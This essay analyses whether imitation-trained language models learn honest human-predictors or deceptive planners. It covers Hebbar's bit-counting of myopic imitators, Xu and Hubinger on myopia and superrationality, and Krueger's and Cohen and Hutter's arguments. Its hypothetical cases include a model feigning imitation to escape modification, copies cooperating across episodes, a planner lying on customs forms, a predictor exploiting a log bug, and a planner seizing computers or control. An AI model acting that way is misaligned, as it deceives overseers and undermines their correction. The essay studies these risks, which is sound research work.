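# How complex an imitation-trained model must be, and what that means for its safety

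## The question and the concepts it uses

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model learns to act by copying records of a demonstrator's behaviour. The demonstrator may be a driver, a chess player or the millions of people whose writing makes up the public internet. Engineers usually judge the model by how closely its behaviour matches the demonstrator's. AI safety researchers also ask what computation the model has learned to produce that match. A model that only predicts a person carries different risks from one that pursues a goal and happens to give the same outputs. Which of the two training produces may depend on which is simpler for a neural network to represent.

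Suppose a company owns a neural network already trained on a large body of text and wants it to answer messages as Ruth, the employee who runs the order desk, would. Engineers collect three years of messages along with Ruth's replies. They then fine-tune the network, meaning they continue training it on this smaller collection, until it gives high probability to her replies.

Researchers already build systems much like this. Hosseini, Mahoor and Dodge (2026), in *Language-Based Digital Twins for Elderly Cognitive Assistance*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, on recorded conversations with five people aged 77 to 83, so that it would answer questions as each of them did. A classifier matched answers to the right person 48.6% of the time for real answers, 44.2% for the imitations and 19.9% for the model before fine-tuning. The last figure is about what random guessing would score.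 This is a fairly imprecise test of likeness, since the classifier also failed on about half of the real answers. Hong and Li (2026), in *Personalized Language Models for One-to-Many Private Communications*, studied email, using 216 test messages from eight users at Enron. They guided a language model with estimates of how each author writes to each contact, without changing the model's weights. The guided replies beat the unguided ones on average, though removing parts of the method gave mixed results.

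Several programs inside the network could reproduce Ruth's replies. One predicts what Ruth would write. Another predicts what the company's log will record as the reply, which for three years has been the same thing. A third works out which reply will get the order shipped soonest, because that is mostly what Ruth was trying to do. Nobody could tell these programs apart on the training data. But if the company starts to store the network's own answers in the log, the program that predicts the log will be predicting its own output instead of Ruth's. If a small lie on a customs form would get an order shipped sooner, the third program would tell it, although Ruth would not. A program with an unrelated goal could also copy Ruth throughout training to keep the engineers from altering it.

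### Imitation by log loss

The usual way to train an imitator is to minimise log loss. For each action that the demonstrator took, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of one half costs one bit, a probability of one eighth costs three, and certainty costs nothing. To make the total penalty small is to make this sum large:

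$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log \pi\left(a^i_h \mid x^i, a^i_{1:h-1}\right)$$

Here $i$ indexes the $n$ records, $x^i$ is the context (the message Ruth received), $a^i_h$ is the action at step $h$, and $\pi$ is the policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) explain in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* why pretraining a language model is also imitation learning. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The action's only effect is to add that token to the text. Next-token prediction is therefore a special case of behaviour cloning, the most basic method of imitation learning. So the company's network has been trained to imitate twice, first everyone who wrote the pretraining text and then Ruth.

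Two models with nearly the same log loss on familiar data can behave quite differently on other data. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) fine-tuned fourteen language models on 10.7 million choices that people had made in 160 psychology experiments. Among the eight models they could compare cleanly, the gap in log loss between best and worst was 0.028 nats on new participants in those experiments (a nat is the unit of log loss under natural logarithms). On eighteen experiments outside the training set, the gap was 0.244 nats. The eight models differ in size and family, and nobody has shown that they run different kinds of program, so the result supports only the general point that a good fit to familiar data does not determine how a model behaves elsewhere.

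Oh and Gobet tested whether models of this sort merely continue the pattern of a participant's earlier choices, as some critics had suspected, by blanking out parts of the prompt. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over chance; without the content of the stimuli and feedback, they fell below chance. So the models do use what the participants saw and were told. This kind of test cannot show whether they do so by simulating a person or in some other way, and Oh and Gobet state that their models do not explain how a choice comes about.

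The loss also scores the model only on histories the demonstrator produced, whereas an imitator in use has to act on histories that include its own choices. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) examined Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter model that other researchers had fine-tuned on the same 160 experiments. Centaur predicted the next choice well from a given history but behaved differently when it had to generate the whole sequence, both on a task in which the rewarded option switches and on a gambling task from its own training set.

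### Myopia

Because log loss scores each output separately, this kind of imitation is myopic training, though the trained network need not itself be myopic. Xu and Hubinger (2021), in *Open Problems with Myopia*, call an agent time-limited myopic when it gives no weight to the future and chooses each output only by its immediate properties. They want this property because such an agent never imitates badly now to make later imitation easier. A copy of Ruth that cared about its accuracy over the coming year might send customers dull, formulaic replies today, because those draw predictable answers and make Ruth easier to copy next week. Xu and Hubinger also describe deception as giving up reward now for reward later, which an agent that gives no weight to the future seems to have no reason to do.

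They then look for ways this could fail. Their test case is a button that gives the agent 1 point in the present episode and takes away 10 in the next. A myopic agent ought to press it. But suppose the agent knows that its earlier copies reason exactly as it does. If it presses, they almost certainly pressed too, and its score for this episode is 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, they almost certainly refrained too, and it scores 0. Refraining therefore gives the higher score within the present episode. Through this reasoning, called superrationality, copies of the agent at different times can cooperate although none of them cares about the future.

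Uncertainty about the date can have a similar effect. If the button instead takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000, an agent should not press it if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is one of those later agents. In the analogous worry about deception, an agent cannot tell whether it is still in training.

Myopia also does not determine an agent's goal. Every sequence of actions, including "do not press the button", fits some myopic goal, so Xu and Hubinger conclude that knowing that an agent is myopic is never enough to show that it is safe. A myopic imitator can also be inaccurate. They imagine one that sees a person buy paperclips, infers that people like to acquire paperclips, and converts the universe into paperclips. There is also disagreement over whether a program that copies a far-sighted person counts as myopic.

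### Description length and the simplicity prior

All the programs described above fit Ruth's replies, so the data alone don't determine which one the network learns. Inductive bias is whatever makes training pick one policy among the many that fit. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, gives the example of a network trained to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. Using either colour or shape gives a perfect score in training, but when the colours are swapped afterwards, the network consistently turns out to have learned colour.

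Much of the argument about imitators assumes that the bias is towards simplicity and measures simplicity by description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that does a thing. Description length depends heavily on what the program can use without having to contain it. A program that predicted Ruth from scratch would have to contain English grammar, knowledge of the shipping trade and a good deal of human psychology. A pretrained network already has much of this in its world model, the part of it that represents how the world works, including people. Given that world model, the description length of the Ruth-predictor counts only what must be added, which is a call to the existing model of how people answer messages and enough detail to single out Ruth. The world model shortens rival programs in the same way, since a planner can use the network's knowledge of shipping as readily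 as a predictor can use its knowledge of people.

A simplicity prior gives a policy with description length $k$ a probability roughly proportional to $2^{-k}$, so each extra bit halves the probability. A difference of 20 bits, less than three typed characters, gives odds of $2^{20}$, or about a million to one, in favor of the shorter policy. If training followed such a prior, tiny differences in length would almost entirely determine which policy it produced. Estimates of length made by hand therefore warrant caution, because using a different programming language to measure length can shift a comparison by more than 20 bits.

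One of the programs that compete under such a prior is a planner, a computation that picks actions by working out their consequences for a goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines this kind of search by a system's internal structure rather than its behaviour, because an object can serve a goal without searching, as a bottle cap does when it keeps water in a bottle.

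A deceptively aligned model has a long-term goal of its own and performs well in training so that it can pursue that goal later. Hubinger and colleagues propose that this can happen only if the goal extends past the next update to the model's weights, the model represents what training selects for, and the model expects the threat of modification to end.

### Four costs that pass for one

The complexity of an imitator can mean the length of its program in bits, the number of parameters in its network, the number of computation steps that must happen in sequence, or the amount of data it needs to learn. The same imitator can be simple by one of these measures and complex by another.

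The program that takes the fewest bits to write down may not be the one that takes the fewest steps to run. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a long maze. A list of every turn through it takes many bits to write down but few steps to follow. A general program that finds a path through any maze is short, but it must search each time it runs. From this they conjecture that pressure towards short programs favours planners, while pressure towards fast programs works against them.

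A network's parameters, or weights, are its adjustable numbers, and their count sets a hard limit on what the network can represent. But parameter count does not closely track program length. An instruction to run a routine ten times in a row adds only a few bits to a program. A standard transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes its input once through a fixed stack of layers and cannot loop back within that pass, so it may need ten copies of the routine in its weights. The fixed stack also limits how many serial steps the model can take before producing each token.

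For data there is a guarantee, which Rohatgi and colleagues restate from earlier work. It holds when the demonstrator is realizable, meaning that the demonstrator's exact policy is among those that the model can represent. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the squared Hellinger distance between imitator and demonstrator, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, is at most

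$$\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies available and $n$ the number of records. Suppose that it takes 1,000 bits to pick out one policy from the set, so that $|\Pi| = 2^{1000}$. To push the bound down to 0.01 with 99% confidence then takes about 140,000 records, and with 2,000 bits about 280,000. Description length does enter the data cost here, but the formula contains nothing about how long the policy takes to run. It is also an upper limit, and real learners may manage with much less.

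Oh and Gobet measured how some of these quantities trade off against each other. Their fine-tuning changed only an adapter, a small set of added weights whose size they could choose. On familiar experiments, a model of 0.6 billion parameters with a large adapter reached a loss of 0.513 nats, about the same as the 0.516 reached by a model of 14 billion with a small adapter. Each doubling of the data helped the larger model less than the one before, with the improvement shrinking from 0.016 nats to 0.008. So even on one data set there was no single answer to how large the imitator must be, and the extra parameters helped mainly on unfamiliar experiments.

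### The competing views

One view is that the shortest available program will usually be one that predicts the person, because pretraining has already supplied the model of people that it uses. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that a flexible model under a simplicity prior should learn an approximate planner, since human decisions come from planning, but may not learn the limits on how far ahead the human plans or how much the human wants. Hubinger argues in his talk that deceptive alignment is the default outcome of machine learning, although he guesses that pretraining on text alone will not produce it. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examine six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction, including Krueger's and the one from deceptive alignment, and conclude that all six are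 flawed.

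## The case that imitating a person is the shortest program

In *How complex are myopic imitators?*, Vivek Hebbar develops the view that the shortest program is usually a predictor of the person. He wrote the essay, which LessWrong's *Myopia* page dates to 8 February 2022, in a training programme for alignment researchers at the Stanford Existential Risks Institute, with Hubinger as his mentor. He asks what a system with a strong simplicity prior is likely to become by default, and compares myopic imitators, which give no weight to the future, with deceptively aligned models that would do equally well in training. By a simple program he means a short one, however long it takes to run.

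Hebbar writes each candidate out roughly as a programmer would, counts the bits, and then adds the bits needed to correct the candidate's mistakes. How well this count applies to a real network depends on how closely the network resembles a program, and he states his assumptions about this at the start.

### Six assumptions

1. The trained network closely approximates a program, in a language that lets programs reuse functions, call themselves and interpret other programs.
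2. The network contains an interpreter, a component that runs algorithms written in the network's own internal vocabulary.
3. Training to zero loss amounts to collecting every program that fits the data perfectly, within some limit on length and running time, and drawing one of them at random under a simplicity prior.
4. Pretraining builds a world model out of reusable functions, and these survive fine-tuning at no cost.
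5. Fine-tuning adds an algorithm that controls the output. The algorithm consists of references to things in the world model, in compressed form, and its length simply adds to the length of the world model.
6. The network can carry out a very large but limited number of computation steps, both in total and one after another.

Hebbar suggests that pressure towards short programs would itself produce the interpreter, because one can shorten a long program in a clumsy language by writing an interpreter for a better language and then a much shorter program in that language. The limit on computation allows every program he considers but rules out AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable model of its surroundings. The limit may also remove the worry that, with unlimited computation, some of the shortest predictors would simulate whole worlds whose inhabitants try to manipulate the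 predictions.

Hebbar expects many readers to think the assumption about the simplicity prior is wrong. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights a little at a time, might never reach the shortest program, and one could reasonably think that which programs it can reach matters more than how short they are. Hebbar gives two reasons for making the assumption anyway. Some research had found that simplicity strongly predicts what networks learn. He also thinks the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis suggests that training mostly finds useful parts already present in a network's random starting weights, instead of building them from partial versions. He allows that the order of learning might still matter a good deal.

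To turn lengths into probabilities, he compares a network to a long random string of $N$ bits and a candidate algorithm to one particular string of $k$ bits. The short string could begin at about $N$ places in the long one, and at each place it matches with probability $2^{-k}$. The chance that it turns up somewhere is therefore roughly

$$N \cdot 2^{-k}$$

as long as that number is small. Since $N$ is the same for every candidate, this amounts to the simplicity prior. Hebbar calls this a rough analogy. He also says that nobody knows which measure of simplicity real networks follow, and that the measures he had seen in the literature looked arbitrary to him.

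He is also "quite confident" that the six assumptions do not apply to current deep learning systems, which seem to him to rely more on circuits (small groups of connected units, each performing a specific function) and interpolation between examples than on programs of this kind. He offers the analysis as a limiting case and hopes the method will also work under more realistic assumptions.

### When a copy of a far-sighted person is myopic

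People plan ahead, so it isn't obvious that a program imitating a person can be myopic. Hebbar uses Xu and Hubinger's definition of myopia and applies it to the algorithm a model runs, regardless of what the model's outputs look like. He then has to say which part of the algorithm must be short-sighted.

In many programs, a generator produces several candidates, perhaps by a crude, partly random rule, and an evaluator selects one. A network that writes text might draft five sentences internally and keep the best. This saves effort when building a generator that gets things right the first time is harder than running a simple one repeatedly and checking the results. Hebbar expects networks to do this many times while producing a single output. He thinks one could roughly describe a person the same way, as a source of half-random thoughts followed by a filter.

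Hebbar calls an evaluator a decision point if its choice could become the final output of the whole system. In his example, two evaluators each narrow down a set of candidates and pass the remaining ones to a third, which chooses the output. All three are decision points, so if any of them uses long-term consequences to choose, those consequences will partly shape the output. The system also contains a model of a human, and an evaluator inside that model represents the human's deliberation. This evaluator is not a decision point, because the system uses its result only as information about the human. He defines a system as myopic if and only if none of its decision points directly uses long-term consequences to choose.

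Suppose a customer wants a refund and the network has drafted two replies, one apologetic and one firm. To choose between them, it runs its model of Ruth, and the simulated Ruth thinks about whether this customer will still be ordering next year. Although she is thinking about the distant future, the network uses her reasoning only to predict that Ruth would probably apologise. The evaluator picks a reply based only on which draft Ruth is more likely to write.

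Hebbar has to draw the line somewhere near here, because a definition that counted the simulated person's plans would rule out every faithful imitator of a human being. But the line is hard to apply to the most direct kind of imitator, which outputs whatever the simulated Ruth decides. Her imagined choice between the two replies becomes the final output, so a literal reading of the definition would make her a decision point. Hebbar acknowledges a general form of this difficulty, which is that his definition needs a clean separation between signals that carry candidate answers and signals that carry other information, and a real network may blend them. In that case, he suggests, one might measure how much of the influence on the output comes from myopic evaluators instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict.

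Hebbar also leaves generators out of the test. A generator that drafts only far-sighted candidates in effect determines the choice before any evaluator sees them. But the standard it implicitly follows may have no description shorter than the generator itself, and Hebbar sees no clear way to judge whether something so opaque is myopic. An imitator could therefore pass his test with all of its foresight in the generator.

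### One call to a model of people

The plainest imitator that Hebbar considers is a single call to a function:

$$\text{humanResponse}(\text{context},\ \text{person},\ \text{input})$$

The context is the situation or the conversation so far. The person is a set of details about a particular human, such as how they talk and what they know about. The input is whatever the person is responding to. For the order desk, these would be the customer's earlier messages, a description of Ruth, and the message that just arrived.

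Hebbar presumes that any very capable model already contains something like this function, because people are a prominent part of the world and a thorough understanding of the world must include how they respond to things. Pretraining on text makes a network especially likely to learn it, since so much of that text consists of one person answering another. An imitator that simply calls this function has no goal, and nothing in the call refers to training, accuracy or the network itself. Hubinger had a different kind of imitator in mind a few months earlier, in the discussion of his post *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021). He thought that if engineers simply train a model to behave like someone, with no other guarantee, they will probably get a model with its own objective that happens to correlate with that person's behaviour. He hoped instead to aim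 training at an agent whose objective is to imitate. Such an agent needs a firm boundary between itself and the world, so that it doesn't seize more computers in order to imitate better, and a way of making decisions that ignores superrational bargains with its other copies. Hubinger argued that agents of this sort need not be very complex, but he also stressed that the total complexity of the specification largely determines how hard it is to train for. The direct call avoids the complexity of these two requirements because it has no goal. Hebbar's analysis excludes programs that explicitly call on a decision theory.

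### What a name costs

Hebbar's algorithms can contain only function names, pointers to things in the world model, and raw data. Raw data adds one bit to an algorithm's length for each bit of information it contains. A yes-or-no fact about Ruth therefore adds one bit if the network could not have guessed it better than a coin toss.

For names and pointers, Hebbar starts from the way that compression software works. It gives common symbols short codes and rare symbols long ones, because that makes the whole file shortest. A network under pressure to be short should do the same with its internal names, so that

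$$\text{cost of a name} \approx -\log_2\left(\frac{\text{occurrences of that name}}{\text{occurrences of all names}}\right)$$

A function that accounts for one in every 1,024 names in the network's internal program takes 10 bits to call, and a function used half as often takes 11. These frequencies count the places where a function's name appears in that program, not words in the training text or the number of times the function runs.

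The shortest program would do better than this, because some names tend to follow others. After a plus sign one expects a number. Hebbar therefore replaces the plain frequency with a conditional probability:

$$\text{cost of a name} \approx -\log_2 P(\text{name} \mid \text{names before it})$$

Suppose the pointer to "office worker" makes up one in 4,096 of all names but a quarter of those that follow a call to humanResponse. Encoding it takes 12 bits without that context and 2 bits with it. An algorithm therefore takes few bits to describe if its parts commonly go together, but a strange combination can take many even when each part is familiar.

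### How training data could change the price

If names get shorter with use, then the relative length of two programs depends partly on what else the network had to learn. Hebbar calls this the salience hypothesis and states three versions of it, which differ in strength.

The weak form of the claim is that the relative complexity of two algorithms can depend on how often different tasks, contexts and concepts appear in the training data. The strong form adds that doubling the number of examples that require a concept shortens the concept's name by one bit. A medium-strong form applies the same rate only to new examples that use the concept in novel ways. Under the strong form, if a concept appeared 64 times as often, its name would become six bits shorter, and a program that mentions it once would become 64 times as likely. Hebbar doubts the strong form more than the medium-strong one, and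 he calls the rate of one bit per doubling somewhat arbitrary.

Data can affect names only through the network's internal program, and Hebbar sees two ways this might happen. More examples of a concept push the network to model it better, and a more developed model makes more internal calls to the functions involved. More varied examples require more kinds of reasoning, which also adds internal code and calls. The strong form of the hypothesis would be true if the amount of data were enough by itself, but only the medium-strong form would be true if variety were also needed. Both forms depend on the network being a compact program that can call its functions from anywhere, and Hebbar expects the whole hypothesis to fail in other networks.

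An algorithm that people have written about may become shorter to specify in a more direct way. Hebbar imagines an algorithm built from four names of 15 bits each, or 60 bits in total, that online articles often discuss as "xyz". A network trained to predict those articles will probably form a concept of xyz that includes the algorithm itself, and can then use the algorithm by pointing to that concept. Even if xyz is only one of the trillion most notable things the network represents, singling it out takes $\log_2 10^{12}$, or about 40 bits. Under the simplicity prior, that 20-bit reduction would make the algorithm about a million times more likely. The estimate omits the instruction to run xyz, which should be short. It also assumes that the network has stored what it learned in a form it can execute. That is a strong assumption, since a network that can describe an algorithm cannot always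 carry it out.

Hebbar tried to keep part of his essay away from web crawlers, the programs that collect text for training sets. In his analysis, some myopic imitators are shorter than the deceptive programs they compete with, and he worried that a public description of the deceptive programs would shorten their internal names and so remove that advantage. He put the detailed comparison in a separate document that people can open easily, and disguised the link so that simple crawlers would not follow it. One reader objected that this small obstacle had made them stop reading and had probably made the work much less accessible. The public text gives the method and conclusions but no bit counts for the deceptive programs, so readers cannot tell from it how large the imitators' advantage is.

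### Paying for wrong predictions

Hebbar brings every candidate program to zero loss by adding a list of memorised corrections for the training data it gets wrong, and he counts the full length of each correction. He does not let the program shorten the list by finding a pattern in its mistakes, because a rule that captures the pattern would be a new algorithm. Good compression takes intelligence, and he thinks a deceptive planner could provide it as well as any other program. For the same reason, he thinks there would still be danger if engineers somehow forced a network to use a safe but imperfect imitator. The network could still develop an unsafe program to make up the difference, possibly the same one it would have used otherwise.

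This example uses invented figures, not Hebbar's, to show how much the corrections can matter. Suppose the network only has to file 1,000 messages as Ruth did, each under one of 128 codes. A program that predicts Ruth's choices takes 60 bits. A program that predicts what the company's log will show takes 80, since it has to refer to the logging software as well as to Ruth. If the log is accurate, both programs fit it equally well, and the human-imitator takes 20 fewer bits.

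Suppose the software has a bug that saves code 120 as 12, and Ruth used code 120 for three of the messages. The data predictor accounts for the bug and correctly predicts 12 for all three. The human-imitator answers 120, as Ruth did, and training counts each answer as wrong. Correcting each answer to match the log takes about 10 bits to identify the message among the 1,000 and 7 bits to specify the logged code among the 128.

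| | Human-imitator | Data predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 60 bits | 80 bits |
| Corrections | 3 × 17 = 51 bits | 0 bits |
| Total | 111 bits | 80 bits |

The human-imitator now trails by 31 bits. Under the simplicity prior, the odds were a million to one in its favour and are now about two billion to one against it. One error of this kind would have left it 3 bits ahead, and two would have put it 14 bits behind.

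Log loss gives nearly the same figure without any list of corrections. If the human-imitator reserves 0.3% of its probability for recording errors and spreads that evenly over the codes, its loss is about 15.4 bits on each of the three surprising labels. It also loses about 4 bits in total on the other 997, because it gives each of them a probability of about 99.7% instead of 100%. The total is roughly 50 bits, compared with 51 in the table.

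The human-imitator's lead stays at 20 bits however many messages there are, but the total length of its corrections grows with the number of messages. At the same rate of error, a million messages would contain 3,000 miscoded ones. Each correction would take about 27 bits because there are more messages to choose from, for a total of about 81,000 bits. So if a large data set has even one kind of predictable flaw that recurs at a steady rate, the human-imitator will eventually lose under this accounting. Unpredictable errors don't put it at a disadvantage, because both programs need a correction for each one. Ruth's own habitual slips don't either, because a good model of Ruth would predict them.

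Much of this comes from the ban on compressing corrections. "Write 12 for 120" is a short instruction. If it took 25 bits, the human-imitator with this one patch would come to 85 bits and trail by only 5. The program would also be fairly harmless, with Ruth's judgement and one recurring clerical error. Hebbar's rule excludes this patch along with the dangerous ones, so in cases like this one it probably penalizes the human-imitator too heavily.

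*A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes a related problem for engineers who want honest answers. They train a model on questions that people have answered with confidence, hoping it will learn to answer honestly. But a model that says whatever a person would say also does well, and if people make predictable mistakes it does better than an honest model, because it reproduces them. It beats the honest model for the same reason that a model of the log beats a model of Ruth, because it is closer to what produced the labels. One remedy from that discussion is to stop requiring an exact match and penalise an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than another. The human-imitator would then not be penalised for answering 120, since no sensible judge would call that clearly worse than 12. However, somebody would have to make those judgements, and the training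 would no longer be plain imitation.

Networks can learn consistent errors. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small transformers on maths problems that each came with a right and a wrong solution. When the wrong solutions followed one consistent rule, the models in nearly every set-up showed no preference for the right ones.

### Hebbar's conclusions

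Under his assumptions, Hebbar finds that myopic imitators usually win among the programs he analysed. One of the two that do best is the straightforward human-imitator. It seems to him to have good properties, but it sometimes loses because it cannot exploit flaws in the data. He calls such exploits Goodhart-style, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less accurate once someone optimises for it. Training loss is supposed to measure likeness to Ruth, but a program can lower it by reproducing the bug in the log.

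The other is the data predictor, which Hebbar says generalises terribly in some cases. One such case is the order desk once the log holds the network's own replies. The log then records whatever the network predicts, so a rude reply or a string of nonsense is as correct a prediction as anything Ruth would have written. The data predictor is still myopic, since it has no plans of any kind. Hebbar's result would therefore be reassuring about deception, but it would not settle whether the network keeps acting like Ruth once its own replies replace hers in the log.

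He asks readers to take the specific results with a grain of salt and values the methodology more.

### Which assumptions carry the result

The program that imitates a person is short because its length doesn't include the network's existing model of people. This way of measuring length suits fine-tuning that brings out an ability the network already has. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) explains that fine-tuning sometimes has to teach a new ability instead. The program then has to contain whatever the network was missing.

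Researchers have begun to measure how many bits it takes to adapt a pretrained model. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score, where the program can use the model's weights without counting them toward its length. No one can compute that minimum, but any program that reaches the score sets an upper limit on it. To find short programs, they compressed prompts and training examples with the model itself, so that text to which the model assigns high probability takes few bits. This is close to Hebbar's rule for assigning bit lengths, applied to ordinary text instead of internal names.

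Olmo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.2% of a set of grade-school maths problems with a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes. Without such a program, the pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6%. The program is tiny compared with the terabytes of text used in pretraining, which supports the idea that the world model provides most of what is needed to solve the problems. But SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, reached its best score on the same problems only with programs of about 6 gigabytes, at least before post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

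Doing maths problems is a different task from imitating Ruth, and shorter programs than these may exist. Even so, 4,358 bits is more than 70 times the length of the human-imitator in the example, and a lead of 20 bits is less than half a percent of it. If real programs are close to that long, estimating by hand can show which of two is shorter only when nearly all of their bits are the same. Some bits would be the same, since the human-imitator and the data predictor both need the description of Ruth, for instance, and its length doesn't affect the comparison.

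The result also depends on how steep the simplicity prior is. If each extra bit made a program only 10% less likely, instead of half as likely, a lead of 20 bits would give odds of about 8 to 1, and the analysis would support only a mild expectation. Training also might not track program length so closely. In Krestnikov's experiments, the models did not prefer the truth more strongly when the false rule took longer to describe. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, published later in 2022, Hebbar and Hubinger remain mostly agnostic about whether the order of learning affects the result. If it has a strong effect, they write, one cannot compare two final models' simplicity to tell which is more likely, and has to reason through training stage by stage.

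Whether training reaches zero loss matters most for the contest between the human-imitator and the data predictor. Spread over 1,000 labels, the 51 bits of corrections come to about 0.05 bits per label. That is close to the gap of about 0.04 bits per choice between the best and worst of Oh and Gobet's models on familiar experiments. Training evidently leaves gaps of roughly that size, so a network could learn the human-imitator and stop before it learned to exploit the bug in the log. With more training or a more capable model, the remaining gain would be larger relative to everything else there is to learn.

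The human-imitator depends less on the internal interpreter than most of its rivals do, and this may be the most robust point in its favour. Pretraining rewards a language model for predicting what people write, so it already connects the model's knowledge of how people write to its output. Fine-tuning then mainly has to indicate which person to predict, which it could do even in a network with no general ability to call functions or run programs. A planner would need a new connection from its conclusions to the output. But pretraining rewards predicting text as it appears on the page, including typing errors, cut-off sentences and copying mistakes, so what it connects to the output may be closer to the data predictor than to the human-imitator.

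## The case that a planner explains human behaviour more simply

Hebbar's shortest imitator uses a model of people that the network already has, and his count leaves out what that model contains. Krueger's argument in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* is about those contents. He expects the model to recover the planning behind human decisions only approximately, so it might carry out a planning process with a goal that people don't have. Such a process would probably also have instrumental goals, such as getting money or control over computers, which help with almost any aim.

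Krueger's example of a near miss is a planner without the person's limits on foresight or wants. Suppose Ruth wants to ship this week's orders by Friday and goes home once they are out. A planner with her aims but without her limits would also consider shipments ten years from now, and would never be satisfied with how much it had shipped. The two might still write the same replies on an ordinary day.

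Krueger adds that the demonstrator need not be human. His argument applies to a network that learns to copy any demonstrator whose decisions are well described as planning over a long horizon, such as a chess engine or another AI agent.

In later discussion, a critic took the worry to be about human-like planning towards a slightly wrong goal, which the critic thought fairly harmless. Krueger replied that he was worried about superhuman planning, which he presumed is simpler than human planning under most reasonable priors. The critic answered that the data would immediately rule out superhuman planners, since nobody in the records takes over the world. Krueger called this a very good argument but had not decided how decisive it was. He pictured a neural network learning in jumps, first learning to plan in general and only later adding the bounds and heuristics that make its planning human,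 with a dangerous period in between. But while a network trains on records, its outputs are used only to calculate the loss. Unless the network could somehow act during training, the dangerous period would matter mainly if engineers stopped training in the middle of it.

Krueger's essay lists three reasons for doubt. The person may know things that aren't in the model's input, in which case the best imitation might be nothing like the person's planning. Small mistakes in the imitation may be harmless. Engineers could also restrict the kinds of model they train to exclude planners. Krueger says he is quite uncertain how much the issue matters.

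### Splitting a person into a planner and a goal

Krueger treats a person as a goal plus a way of pursuing it, and argues that the danger comes from getting one of the two wrong. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour can separate the two at all. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from what they do.

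In their set-up, a person moves through a set of states and takes one action in each. The policy $\dot\pi$ lists those actions. A reward function $R$ gives every action in every state a value between −1 and 1. A planner $p$ is any function that turns a reward function into a policy, so it holds all of the person's rationality and all of their biases. A pair fits the person if

$$p(R) = \dot\pi$$

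Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the machine already has the person's exact policy, so further observation could not help it. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the description length of the pair.

If any planner is allowed, every reward function fits every person, because some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. One might hope that a simplicity prior would remove the silly pairs, but three of them turn out to be among the shortest:

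- a planner that ignores its reward function and always outputs Ruth's policy, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a greedy planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what Ruth does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what Ruth does and 0 for anything else.

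The proof starts with the shortest pair that fits Ruth, which has length $K$. One short instruction applies its planner to its reward function to get her policy, and another turns that policy into any of the three pairs above. If the instructions together take at most $c$ bits, each of the three pairs has a length of at most $K + c$. No fitting pair is shorter than $K$, so all three are within $c$ bits of the minimum. The proof only works in a programming language where these instructions are short, and one can invent strange languages where they aren't.

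Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also takes only a short instruction. So a description of Ruth as a competent worker who wants orders to arrive is about as long as one in which she wants orders to go astray and always chooses the worst way to make that happen.

Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that any split people would find reasonable is longer than the silly ones. They argue that a reasonable split must state which of a person's habits are biases and how strong each one is, and that people disagree about this. One objection is that the shortest program for Ruth's policy might compute it from the reasonable split, in which case the split would add no length. Even then, the sign-reversed pair would be almost as short, so simplicity alone would not be enough to choose between them. A follow-up, *normative assumptions need not be complex*, proposes adding assumptions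 that single out a reasonable reward function.

The ambiguity is harmless for a learner that only has to copy Ruth, because every pair that fits her behaviour gives the same action in every state. It becomes harmful if someone extracts the reward function and gives it to a better planner. If the reward is the sign-reversed one, that planner would try to lose orders. Even a far-sighted planner given the reward for doing what Ruth does would keep copying her, since copying already earns the maximum reward at every step.

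So the theorem gives Krueger's worry little direct support. It concerns different explanations of exactly the same policy, whereas his near miss is a different policy that agrees with Ruth's on the training data. The theorem also casts some doubt on his starting point, because a short program for Ruth's behaviour need not contain a separate goal and a general planner that could pursue that goal without her limits.

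### Cohen and Hutter's reply

In a November 2025 paper in *AI Magazine*, Cohen and Hutter answer a bolder version of the argument, close to Krueger's later clarification. In this version, "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would". The simplest description of some human actions in an imitator's data will therefore be that they are optimal, and the imitator will act optimally itself in similar contexts. The last step of the argument is that the optimal way to accomplish most things involves first gaining control over humanity.

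Suppose that everything people did in a few contexts happened to be optimal. The imitator would still have to account for the rest of the data, in which people act like people. To explain the optimal actions as planning, it would need a model in which humans behave as humans in most contexts but pursue goals X, Y and Z optimally in contexts A, B and C. Cohen and Hutter call this "curiously cumbersome". The model of ordinary human behaviour already covers those contexts, so the exceptions add bits to the program without improving its fit. This objection would not apply to a data set made up entirely of optimal actions, but people generally can't recognise optimal actions, and it is unclear how anyone could collect them.

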